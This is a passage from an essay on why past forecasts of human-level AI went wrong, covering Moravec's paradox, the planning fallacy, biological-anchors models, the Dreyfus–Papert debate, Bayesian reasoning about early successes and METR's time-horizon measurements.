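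Machines turned out to have the opposite strengths to people. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox, and it is central to the account of failed predictions in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021).

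Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good sight and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent. People do the older things so well that they don't notice doing them. A woman who crosses a crowded station while talking on the phone is tracking dozens of moving bodies, but she would say she was just talking on the phone. If she had to multiply 47 by 86 in her head, she would feel the effort. If she judged machines by that feeling, she would be impressed by a calculator and assume that crossing the station would be easy for a machine.

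Simon made this mistake in print when he wrote that nothing of interest in cognition happens in less than a tenth of a second, which he gave as the time it takes to recognise your mother. The builders of expert systems ran into the same problem. The specialists they interviewed relied on common sense without knowing it, so it never got into the rules.

Mitchell lists four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfidence about AI.

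- Success at a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence, an assumption that critics call the first-step fallacy.
- What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- A program or a test has something to do with the human ability it is named after.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body.

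The point about names comes from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers would call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell finds the same problem in benchmarks. By 2021 machines had beaten human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, which could suggest that machines could read. But they got those scores partly by picking up statistical shortcuts in the questions.

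Whether intelligence needs a body is an open question, so it is odd to call either answer a fallacy. Language models have no bodies, and they have proved famous theorems. Even if they borrowed bodily experience from the people whose text they learned from, that has already been enough for a great deal of intellectual work, and intellectual work is all that AGI requires.

By late 2026 Moravec's paradox still held for some tasks but not others. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways for driving into a construction closure. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on research mathematics than on operating a computer, which most office workers would find easier. But conversation no longer fits the paradox. In 2021 Mitchell listed it among the activities that are effortless for people and hardest for machines, but in 2025 judges mistook GPT-4.5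 for a person in most of their conversations.

Mitchell also criticised a 2016 rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, either then or in the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), citing measurements by the evaluator METR, says that AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds. Ng's rule has therefore held up fairly well for work on a computer, but not for walking through a crowd.

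The paradox is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Mitchell puts Go and translation among the things that were relatively easy for machines, yet both once looked a long way off. Chess, the standard example of an easy problem, took decades longer than Simon predicted. The paradox helps to explain why the founders expected success at chess to carry over to everything else, but it can't explain why they underestimated how long chess itself would take.

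### Forecasting without practice

A forecaster with poor intuitions could still improve by seeing how their predictions turned out, but forecasters of AGI rarely get the chance. The table compares AGI forecasting with some of the conditions for good judgement that Armstrong and Sotala took from psychological research.

| Experts judge well when | Forecasts of AGI |
|---|---|
| The task repeats | AGI arrives for the first time only once |
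| They soon learn whether they were right | The answer may take decades |
| They agree about what they are judging | They disagree about what counts as AGI |
| They can break the problem into parts | Nobody has a complete list of the parts |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Many rely on their own impressions |
| People expect some errors | People do |

Armstrong and Sotala considered only the last of these clearly favourable. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could date. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, they wrote, because new ideas don't come on schedule. AGI might be even harder to date, since a mathematician at least knows what she has to prove. They were right that the Riemann hypothesis was hard to date. Even Terence Tao's prediction, made a month before the proof, was off by more than two decades.

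Bad conditions, such as a lack of feedback, explain why a forecaster would be wrong but not why he would be confident. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained the confidence in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They describe an editor who reads a manuscript and thinks that only one novel in twenty has impressed him more. Asked about sales, he will probably predict that the book will be in the top 5%. But sales are hard to predict from a manuscript, so his best guess should be much closer to the average. He has matched his forecast to the strength of his impression without considering how well his impressions predict sales.

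Simon may have done something similar in 1957. He had helped write a program that proved theorems when hardly anyone had seen a machine do that, and it would have been natural to expect a future as remarkable as the program. The same habit would make someone unimpressed by a program too pessimistic, so it explains extreme forecasts in general, but early dates only among people who were impressed.

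### Which predictions people remember

Forecasters as a group may have been less confident than their published predictions suggest. In the 1972 survey, 27% of computer scientists expected adult human-level machines within twenty years. If nine of the 27 optimists in a group of a hundred researchers with the same mix of opinions published a date, and only three of the other 73 did, three-quarters of the published dates would fall within twenty years, even though only 27 of the hundred researchers expected such machines that soon.

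Nobody knows what proportion of researchers held each view, but there is evidence that opinion was more varied than the famous quotations suggest. At the 1961 panel, Claude Shannon described a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they thought machines resembled brains. It ranged from people who thought of computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", on the optimistic side. Muehlhauser could not find out whether a copy of the chart survives.

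Later writers then choose which published statements to quote. Muehlhauser counts Shannon among the early sceptics, but Mitchell presents him as an optimist. She quotes his confident prediction, made in 1961, that within 10 or 15 years there would be something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". Shannon may have thought that such a robot would still fall well short of human intelligence, or he may have been in a different mood. Either way, a reader who saw only one account would get the wrong idea of him.

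The press favours bold statements too, as Darrach's article in *Life* and the newspaper reports about the perceptron showed. But selection can't be the only reason. Minsky published his 1967 forecast himself, and Good published four. The 27% in the survey weren't chosen for their boldness either, and they were all wrong.

### Money and rivalry

Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Competition for grants could have this effect. If one laboratory tells a funder that it needs ten years, another that honestly says thirty will look slow. The second laboratory can either lose the grant or promise ten years too, and the next applicant then has to promise results even sooner. Winston worried that the new fad for expert systems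 would raise "romantic expectations" and end in disappointment again.

His account doesn't fit the dates very well, at least for AGI. Bold predictions were common in the 1960s, when the leading laboratories had plenty of money, and nearly disappeared from print after the funding cuts of 1973 and 1974. Scarce money may have led researchers to exaggerate what their programs could do, but not to promise human-level machines. Turing published his forecast in a philosophy journal, and Good had no AI laboratory to fund.

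Today's companies compete for far larger sums, and they have another reason to sound certain. Fisher and Severini trace it to a paper that Vernor Vinge wrote for NASA in 1993. Vinge argued that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would do anything to build them first. A chief executive who believes this has little reason to hold back, because a rival would go ahead anyway. So she raises more money, hires more researchers and tells investors that AGI is coming. Her rivals see the spending, conclude that she knows something they don't, and do the same.

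A forecast of AGI can attract money that brings AGI closer. Belief in the forecast is therefore partly self-fulfilling, but it is not evidence of how much work remains. Fisher and Severini base their argument on what believers have written. They show that believing AGI is inevitable gives companies a reason to race, but they did not measure how much this belief has changed anyone's predicted date.

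A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has an interest in it. An estate agent who says that a house will sell within a month wants the commission, but may still be right. Some members of the 2025 expert panel discounted Demis Hassabis's prediction about the Millennium problems because he had an interest in it, but he turned out to be nearly right. The superforecasters, who had much less at stake in AI's success, were much too pessimistic about it.

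People on every side of the debate accuse one another of bad motives. Fisher and Severini quote Marc Andreessen, an investor who makes money when AI companies do well, as calling some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" hoping for regulation that would keep out competitors. The prominent critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that techno-optimism rests more on a political ideology than on science. Sceptics have incentives too, since a critic who has built a reputation on AI's failures loses some of it when AI succeeds. Minsky and Papert, whose book helped end funding for neural networks, favoured a rival approach.

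A forecaster's motive is a good reason to check a forecast against other evidence, but it isn't enough to refute the forecast, because almost every forecaster has some motive.

### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nothing to gain from a low estimate. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy, and noted that it often occurs even when people are penalised for guessing too low. They attributed it to the "internal approach", in which a planner thinks through the steps of the job but doesn't ask how long similar jobs have taken.

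Thinking through the steps of a plan is misleading because each step can be likely to go well even when the whole plan isn't. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. If a job depends on ten such things, each with an independent 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that they all do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The best-known experiments are in Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In one, the researchers asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university, all close to finishing an honours thesis, when they would hand it in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. The students also estimated when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by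 their own worst-case date. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who had not finished two terms later, so the true average was longer.

In later studies the researchers used everyday tasks, such as essays and fixing a bicycle, and asked the students how sure they were.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished when predicted | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | Not asked |
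| Academic work planned for the week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| Coursework, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% |

The students who did the coursework thought aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, 3% what might go wrong, and 7% their own past experience. In another study, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect their past experience with the prediction they were about to make, and the bias disappeared. The predictions were still useful for comparing students, since those who expected to take longer usually did.

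Simon's and Minsky's errors were too big to explain in the same way as the students' errors about their theses. The students' tasks took at most about 1.8 times as long as they had predicted. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as he had allowed. Minsky allowed a generation, or 25 to 30 years, and if it had taken 1.8 times as long, his prediction would have come true by about 2021.

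The students had also written essays before and knew the steps, while no one has built an AGI. Kahneman and Tversky said that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no past cases to draw on. For such problems they suggested changing the question. A company whose new product resembles nothing before it can still look up how far its other new products went over budget.

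Past AI predictions can be judged by comparing how long they took to come true with how long the forecasters had allowed. Simon's chess prediction took four times as long, Turing's forecast for his imitation game about one and a half times as long, and Hassabis's prediction about a Millennium problem about 1.1 times as long. But Rémi Coulom guessed ten years for Go, and it took two. These are a few famous cases, and they exclude predictions that haven't come true yet. They give no reliable way to correct a new date. The planning fallacy is also a partial explanation, since it can account only for the dates that were too early.

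### Computers as powerful as brains

Some forecasters tried to rely less on intuition by using measurements. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extended the trend in computing power and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

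Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 2,000 times Moravec's, which should have worried anyone who used either. But if the computing power available doubles every year, a factor of 2,000 adds only about eleven years to the predicted date, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The method therefore looks very safe, since a forecaster can be wrong about the brain by a factor of a thousand and still expect to get the decade roughly right.

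Kurzweil also answered the objection that every trend runs out. He agreed that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argued that a faster-growing one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended this law back to the Big Bang and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. A graph of computer chips can't confirm a theory of history that broad.

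Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have
- how much they know about building minds
- how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge.

Forecasters study computing power closely because it is the only factor that makes a neat graph, even if it is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky compared predicting AGI from computing power to predicting it from electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks that AGI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines and brains use power very differently, and he saw no reason to think that they use computation in the same way.

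Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec predicts AGI for around 2010. Several commenters objected that the real Moravec had been more careful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano read Moravec's book *Mind Children* as predicting major effects from AI between 2010 and 2030, and another reader cited its heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. If they are right, Moravec's forecast, one of the most frequently mocked in the field, has not failed yet.

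Carl Shulman, who also studies AI forecasting, defended the use of computing power. He pointed out that it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few, so computing power was the biggest change. Christiano gave figures from computer chess. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, but no practical amount of hardware would have made the 1995 software play at the level of 2015. Hardware matters more for winning the 1995 championship and software for reaching the 2015 level, so neither trend is enough to predict a date.

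The most elaborate of these forecasts was the one that provoked Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using several comparisons with biology, including the human brain and all the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution. She then estimated when that much computation would be available for training, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

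Yudkowsky pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked decades earlier that every AI forecast puts the goal thirty years in the future, and Yudkowsky suspected that a model with so many adjustable numbers would produce a thirty-year forecast whatever the truth was.

By February 2026 the forecast did look wrong, but in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten concluded that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices, but badly wrong on how fast methods would improve. She had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs and adjusted its estimate towards slower progress. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

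Small differences in a yearly growth rate compound into very large ones. Cotra's model projected that effective computing power for training would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. If the gap to AGI is a factor of 10¹², growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in about 12. An analyst who put the newer figures into a later version of the model got AGI in 2030, a date that Cotra's original model had given less than a 10% chance.

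This partly supports both sides. The forecast failed because it misjudged progress in knowledge, which Yudkowsky had said nobody could graph. But he also expected that AGI would probably need a quite different method, and Astral Codex Ten found no sign of one. Most of the progress had come from the larger computers that Cotra was measuring. Yudkowsky had made his own forecast in 1999, as a teenager, giving 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would go on to transcend humanity.

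### Confident denials

People have also been confident that machines would not do things they later did. Some of them had become cautious after the field's failures. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was told to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Machine learning researchers took care to distinguish their work from AI, which had a bad reputation. In the 1980s, older researchers warned younger ones not to repeat the claims of the 1960s.

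Although this was good advice about making promises, it was poor evidence of what machines could do. The collapse of a company that sold expert systems showed that its product was not worth the price, but it was much weaker evidence of what neural networks would be able to do in 2026. Talking about AGI could also damage a young researcher's career, so those who expected it had a reason to keep quiet. The bias in published views may therefore have reversed, from favouring bold predictions to favouring cautious ones.

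Other denials rested on arguments that AI was impossible. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it, but Muehlhauser found little in his book to support the second claim. Taube also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play checkers. The philosopher J. R. Lucas relied on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true statement that the system can't prove. Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true, so a mind must be more than a machine. Armstrong and Sotala reply that he treated a computer as a perfect logical system, when a real program may be more like a person, who can be inconsistent and still function.

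Hubert Dreyfus made better arguments, and Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods was largely correct. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time, so these claims were mistaken if read literally.

Ordinary habits of thought can also make forecasts too late. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when someone else would finish a task, and this time the predictions were too late. If the same holds for technology, researchers would tend to be too optimistic about their own projects and outsiders too pessimistic. Shannon wrote in 1963 that people extend the recent past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. If a quantity was 1 last year and is 2 now, it will reach 7 in five years if it grows in a straight line, but 64 if it doubles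 every year.

Finally, some critics of biological anchors took the model's uncertainty as a reason not to worry about AGI. Astral Codex Ten calls this reasoning the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". The critics were right that the model was full of guesses, but Cotra's worst guess made its forecast date too late.

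## Is early success evidence that the goal is near?

Some of AI's founders saw their early programs succeed and wrongly concluded that machines would soon match people. Some forecasters have now drawn a similar conclusion from the AI proofs of 2026. Whether they are reasoning any better depends on how strong success at one task is as evidence about a goal as broad as AGI.

### The monkey in the tree

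In the early years of AI research, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel identified a mistake behind the field's optimism, which he called the first-step fallacy. It is the mistake of treating success on an easy version of a problem as proof of progress towards solving the hard version. Dreyfus (2007) recalls in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that his brother, who worked at RAND, joked that by this reasoning a monkey had begun the journey to the Moon when it first went up a tree.

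A monkey twenty metres up a tree is twenty metres closer to a Moon overhead. A chart of its height will keep rising until it runs out of taller trees, but no tree reaches the Moon, and climbing teaches a monkey nothing about rockets. A machine's test scores can rise in the same way without the machine being on a path to AGI. Anyone who argues from the scores to AGI is also assuming that the method behind them can reach it, and that assumption needs separate evidence. Dreyfus later pointed out that calling something a "first step" makes the same assumption, because there can be a first step only if there is a last one.

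This objection removes one reason to think AGI is near, but it gives no reason to think AGI is far away. An observer who could see only the height could mistake a rocket in its first second of flight for a monkey climbing a tree.

Dreyfus had a specific reason to think that the early successes of AI researchers in the 1960s were not progress towards general intelligence. They tested their programs in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which the programmer had already decided which few features could matter. In ordinary life a program would have to work that out for itself. Marvin Minsky believed that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus replied that storing the facts was easy compared with knowing which of them were relevant at a given moment. Minsky then suggested giving programs standard descriptions of typical situations, such as a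 birthday party, with the relevant facts attached. But the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and for that it would need another description, and so on without end. If Dreyfus was right, a program that succeeded in a micro-world had avoided the hard problem rather than solved a small part of it.

Dreyfus's later example was Cog, a humanoid robot that the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out to build in the 1990s. Brooks had made robots that moved about as capably as insects, and Cog was meant to speak, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had progressed more slowly than expected and had run short of graduate students. Dreyfus answered that the students would have stayed if there had been real progress. His argument is weak,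 since students leave projects for many reasons, but the exchange shows how hard it is to distinguish slow progress from no progress.

### Ladders, aeroplanes and rockets

Brooks himself became one of the field's best-known sceptics. *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, which he wrote in about 2020, extends the old remark that nobody will reach the Moon by building longer ladders. It compares the field's first decades to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects present-day AI to change the world as much. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, which no aeroplane can reach, however much it is improved. Getting there takes a rocket, which works on different principles, and he thinks nobody has invented the equivalent for AI.

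Brooks also believes that nobody knows how hard it will be to reach human-level intelligence. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Surface gravity and the speed needed for orbit would both double. Because a rocket has to lift its own fuel, doubling the speed squares the ratio of its weight at launch to its weight without fuel, so a ratio of 20 would become 400. Two hundred years ago nobody knew enough to say whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, and Brooks believes people are equally ignorant about human-level intelligence today.

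Such deep ignorance would justify a very wide range of dates, including early ones. Yet Brooks says the date he gives in surveys is usually ten or twenty times further off than the next most pessimistic person's. He also admits that he held this belief before he looked for an analogy to fit it. The analogy explains his view clearly but does not add evidence for it.

One of his readers objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while there are many stages between present AI and human-level AI, because a machine can have some of the abilities that make up a mind without having them all. The reader preferred a comparison with chemists who learned to make the substances found in living things. People had once thought this impossible without a "vital force", but chemists made one substance after another, each more complex than the last. If minds are like that, human-level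 AI need not depend on a single great invention that is still missing. The reader did warn that useful intermediate products encourage people to keep extending a method even when it cannot reach the goal.

### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus first attacked the field in 1965 in a paper for RAND called "Alchemy and AI". In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh describe him as an intelligent outsider with no background in the subject, and call his predictions "astoundingly prescient". He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that the ambiguity of human language would defeat the programs of the day. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and finally disappointment. He also stressed how much people rely on context and unconscious mental processes. Muehlhauser calls his critique the most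 substantive of the early years.

But Armstrong and colleagues also found that Dreyfus took his predictions to extremes. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do. He thought nobody could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers went on to win at chess, translate between languages and prove theorems. Dreyfus later said he had never called such things impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think his 1965 paper strongly suggests he believed progress would soon stop.

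One commenter on the study Armstrong co-wrote compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. Someone who answers "never" to every question about what AI will do is right until AI does it, but we learn little from his being right. Armstrong replied that, unlike a stopped clock, Dreyfus had given correct reasons.

The fiercest reply to Dreyfus came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he then taught. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs already did. Papert thought the claim about a limit was useless unless someone could say where the limit was. He also denied that the field had stagnated. Dreyfus wrote about computer chess as if nothing had happened since a child beat an unfinished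 program in 1960, but a newer program had since beaten Dreyfus himself.

Papert also explained why a healthy field might look stagnant from outside. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s, engineers working on supersonic airliners each solved a narrow technical problem, and few could have built an aeroplane alone. An observer who counted only finished machines would think aviation had slowed down while it was maturing.

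His strongest point was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade of computing. Even if those machines had failed at a task, Papert wrote, someone could still ask whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would succeed. Dreyfus also tended to assume that if one method failed, every method would. This is the first-step fallacy in reverse, since it takes an early failure as proof that a goal is out of reach, rather than an early success as proof that it is close. Funders made much the same mistake soon afterwards, when they largely gave up on neural networks because of proofs about simple ones.

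Dreyfus's views were a better guide than Papert's to the following twenty years, but Papert's were better over the following sixty. A funder who listened only to Dreyfus in 1968 would have avoided several disappointments, but would have had no reason to expect language models.

### How likely was the success anyway?

A success can be evidence that a goal is near without proving it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, and then an AI system does something impressive. She thinks the system had a 90% chance of doing this by now if AGI is near. To know how much to change her estimate, she also needs the chance that the system would have done it by now if AGI is far off.

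We can picture 1,000 possible worlds that all looked the same to her before the success. AGI is near in 100 of them, and the success happens in 90 of those. AGI is far away in the other 900. If the success had a 60% chance of happening in each of those, it happens in 540. AGI is then near in 90 of the 630 worlds with the success, or 14%. If that chance was only 10%, the success happens in 90 of the 900, and AGI is near in 90 of the 180 worlds with the success, or 50%.

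The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the chance of the success when AGI is far away, her new estimate is:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × *p*)

| Chance of the success if AGI is far away | New chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |

In the top row, the success was just as likely whether AGI was near or far, so she has learned nothing from it about which is true. Likewise, monkeys climb trees whether or not anyone is about to reach the Moon. Someone who commits the first-step fallacy notices that we would expect the success if AGI were near, but doesn't ask whether we would also expect it if AGI were far.

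Even a result that most forecasters failed to foresee can be weak evidence that AGI is near. If a success had a 9% chance when AGI is near and a 6% chance when it is far away, her estimate would rise only to 14%, as it did with 90% and 60%. The two chances affect her estimate only through their ratio, so how surprising the success was makes no difference.

Successes with a common cause are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose two results are each three times as likely if AGI is near. If they are independent, the first raises a 10% estimate to 25%, and the second raises it to 50%. If one advance in training produced both, the second result was already likely once the first had happened, so the estimate should stay close to 25%.

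### From chess to the Riemann hypothesis

Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have been strong evidence that AGI was near if great chess required something like general intelligence, as many of AI's founders believed, because a computer champion would then have been very unlikely while AGI was still far away. But Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, using rules that its builders had tuned for chess, and it could not do anything else. Once people knew this, they could see that fast enough hardware would have produced a champion whether or not AGI was near. The evidence includes how the computer won as well as the fact that it won, which puts this case close to the top row of the table.

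AlphaGo's victory at Go in 2016 was somewhat better evidence, because the program had learned to judge positions from examples and practice. DeepMind later used a similar method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi, although it had to train a separate network for each. Still, board games have exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Few real problems offer all of that, so the result gave people who believed AGI was far away little reason to change their minds.

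Language models are harder to explain away. One model can translate, summarise a contract, write code and pass as a person in conversation, though its builders didn't program each task separately. It also handles ambiguity and context fairly well, and these were among the main reasons Dreyfus expected machines to fail. A sceptic can answer that the training text contains countless examples of people doing these things, so the model may be less general than its range of tasks suggests. Even so, hardly anyone who thought in 1990 that AGI was distant would have predicted such a machine.

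The proofs of 2026 should have changed some people's minds more than others'. Some sceptics on the 2025 expert panel had said that Olympiad medals showed little, because a Millennium problem needs new concepts. They were in effect saying that such a proof was unlikely while AGI was far away, so by their own reasoning they should now think it much more likely that AGI is near. Someone who had said beforehand that mathematics was a special case, because a computer can check every step, could reasonably change their view less.

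Neither group can fairly choose its number after seeing the result. A machine's success at a task does not by itself show that the task needed little intelligence. This was true of chess, but people learned it by looking at how the machine worked. An explanation is more convincing if it also predicts what machines will do next. If AI succeeded at mathematics because computers can check proofs, it should also improve quickly at programming and more slowly at work that is hard to score. The best-known measurements of AI's progress come from a group that has begun to test this prediction.

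### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, so a model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers arrive at this figure. They collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. They pay professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and combine the times of those who succeed. They then run each model six times on each task and fit a curve that links its success rate to the length of the task:

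log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of *α*/*β*. For example, if *α* is 3 and *β* is 0.5, with *t* in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same model would succeed at about 82% of eight-minute tasks and 18% of tasks that take eight and a half hours.

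The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. People often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone, but models usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

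The chart of these horizons became famous because it rose steadily. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons doubled every seven months for models released since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

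Forecasters who relied on the old trend soon fell behind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, a METR researcher calculated that the old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher's own month-old forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

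### How far the line can be extended

The 27-hour figure came from new tasks, so plotting it at the end of the old chart could be misleading. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks and 20 on the new ones. Someone who joined the two sets would see a jump of two-thirds, or nearly three months of progress at the current pace, though the model had not changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, most of the change in its estimates came from the new selection of tasks and from random variation. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same models on both sets and measuring the difference.

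METR needed harder tasks because the best models had become too capable for the old ones, and it warned that readings above 16 hours on them were unreliable. Even the earlier figures were rough. A note by one of the main authors (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A plausible error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Doubling every horizon, for example, would raise the line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which the analysis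 could not rule out.

But equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a tenfold increase. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take months.

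Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which one extra point always means the same gain in capability, the way one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Without such a scale, a curve can show that models are improving but not how much of the distance to AGI they have covered.

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around September 2027. At the older pace of seven months, they would get there in the middle of 2028. Both dates are near because so few doublings remain, and both are earlier than the original trend's date of 2030.

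It is much harder to say what a horizon of several years would mean. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. According to the January note, the tasks can't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular advice from a manager, or one who gets none. An AGI might also be able to do tasks of any length, in which case the curve must bend upwards at some point. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one number that sets how sharply it bends can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for determining which value is right.

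### Telling a tree from a rocket

If AI's recent gains come from some general improvement, rather than progress on particular tasks, they should also appear in tasks for which nobody trained it. The evidence is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use, but at very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. The similar trends suggest that something general is improving, although developers have been working on many of these tasks too.

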